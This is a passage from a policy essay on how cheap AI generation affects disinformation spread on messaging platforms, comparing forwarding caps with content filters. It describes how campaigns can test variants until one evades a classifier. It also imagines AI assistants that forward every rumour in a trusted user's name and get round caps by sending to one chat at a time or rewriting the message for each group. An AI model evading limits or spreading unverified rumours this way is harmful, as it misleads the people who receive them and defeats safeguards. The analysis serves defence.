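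This helps only if someone has recognised the story as dangerous. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the typical AI video received its first Community Note 11.3 hours after it appeared, compared with 9.1 hours for real footage with a false caption. Users agreed more often about the notes on AI videos, perhaps because they could point to visible mistakes. Either delay would have been too long in the half hour before the attack in Murki.

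Traces of AI generation are a less promising shared feature. Chrysidis and colleagues also found that detectors lose accuracy as new generators appear. A rule about accusations against strangers can stay the same when the generators change.

Campaigns can also test variants before using them, so a classifier's published recall of 90% offers little protection. If the classifier misses one version in ten at random, finding one that passes takes ten attempts on average. At current prices, ten attempts would cost $0.0015 for text, $0.20 for pictures and $15 for 30-second videos.

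A classifier's mistakes are rarely random. If it can detect the underlying accusation, it may catch every version, and each post it catches gives the platform a reason to ban the account that sent it. A campaign can test its posts much more easily if it has its own copy of the classifier. Platforms therefore have a reason to keep their models private, though this makes it harder for outside researchers to measure the models' recall.

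Cheaper computing does nothing about encryption or missing local knowledge, and human reviewers do not become 13 times cheaper every year.

### When software does the forwarding

Friction has its own weak premise, that a person must decide to forward each message. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, could forward messages instead. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. The estimate covers agents of all kinds, and there is no evidence that many of them forward messages.

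An agent with a bought account has no friends among its contacts, a problem that already limits fake accounts. An assistant with access to a real person's chats is more worrying. If a parent told it to pass on any urgent warning about children's safety to the other parents, it would forward every kidnapping rumour in the name of someone the recipients trust.

A few such assistants could change the result. If 2% of recipients had one and the rest forwarded the ordinary rumour with probability 1.5%, the average *p* would rise to about 3.5%. *R* would then be about 1.7 with a cap of five, so the rumour would grow, and 0.35 with a cap of one.

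Even that assumes the assistant won't get around the cap by forwarding the message to one chat at a time until it has reached all the user's groups.

Limiting how many chats in total one account can send copies of a message to in a day would restrict both people and software. The app could count these copies on the phone without judging their content, though it would have to recognise a saved copy that the user sent as new. An assistant that rewrites the warning for each group would still get around the limit. The platform would then have to limit how many messages of any kind an account can send, as it already does when it bans accounts for bulk messaging.

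### Demand that old footage already meets

Another reply is that cheap generation may change little because people who want inflammatory material already have plenty. In the data that Chrysidis and colleagues collected, real pictures and videos with false descriptions remained the largest category even after good generators became available. Recycled footage is free, and it was enough for the kidnapping rumours. An angry user who already sees more hostile posts than they can read will not become twice as angry if the number of posts doubles.

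This is a good argument about people who regularly seek out such material. It is weaker in the first hours of a crisis, when a whole town wants to know what has happened and no real footage exists. The same is true for places and languages that had little material before. Translating a voiceover once required a fluent speaker and now costs a few cents, if a model handles the language well enough.

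Creators can also have reasons to produce more than their audiences ask for. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) argues that ranking algorithms favour violent and polarising content, and that platforms' payment schemes encourage unscrupulous influencers to circulate more of it. A video that costs $1.50 to make has to earn only slightly more than that to be worth posting. Removing payments for such videos would weaken this incentive without requiring platforms to slow reshares or find every harmful post.

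### The assumptions that decide the result

The last table compares a tighter cap with a filter that removes inciting messages before anyone sees them. In the starting case, 1.5% of readers forward a message and the campaign initially reaches 1,000 people. The figures are total views, and each cap applies at every step.

| What cheap generation changes | Cap of 5 | Cap of 1 | Cap of 5, with a filter |
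|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (filter's recall is 90%) | 4,000 | 1,200 | 400 |
| More messages, but people read no more than before | 4,000 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 100 times as many people first reached | 400,000 | 118,000 | 40,000 |
| 100 times as many people first reached, and recall falls to 50% | 400,000 | 118,000 | 200,000 |
| 100 times as many people first reached, and 4% of them forward | Keeps growing | 167,000 | Keeps growing |

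The number of people first reached affects the total most, and neither defence controls it. Limits on new accounts, bulk messaging and payments to creators do more to reduce it.

The choice between the defences depends on the filter's recall, the share of inciting messages it catches. For the ordinary rumour, the filter does better than the tighter cap if its recall is above about 71%. In 2021, Facebook internally estimated its recall at about 0.6%. Current models should do much better, but no platform has published its recall for incitement, and on WhatsApp a filter on the company's servers would catch nothing.

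Even excellent recall is not enough by itself for the frightening rumour. With a cap of five, each message the filter misses reaches twice as many people at each step as at the last, until the platform recognises it or the rumour runs out of new readers. With a cap of one, the same message reaches fewer than two people for each person who first receives it, so each miss does much less damage.
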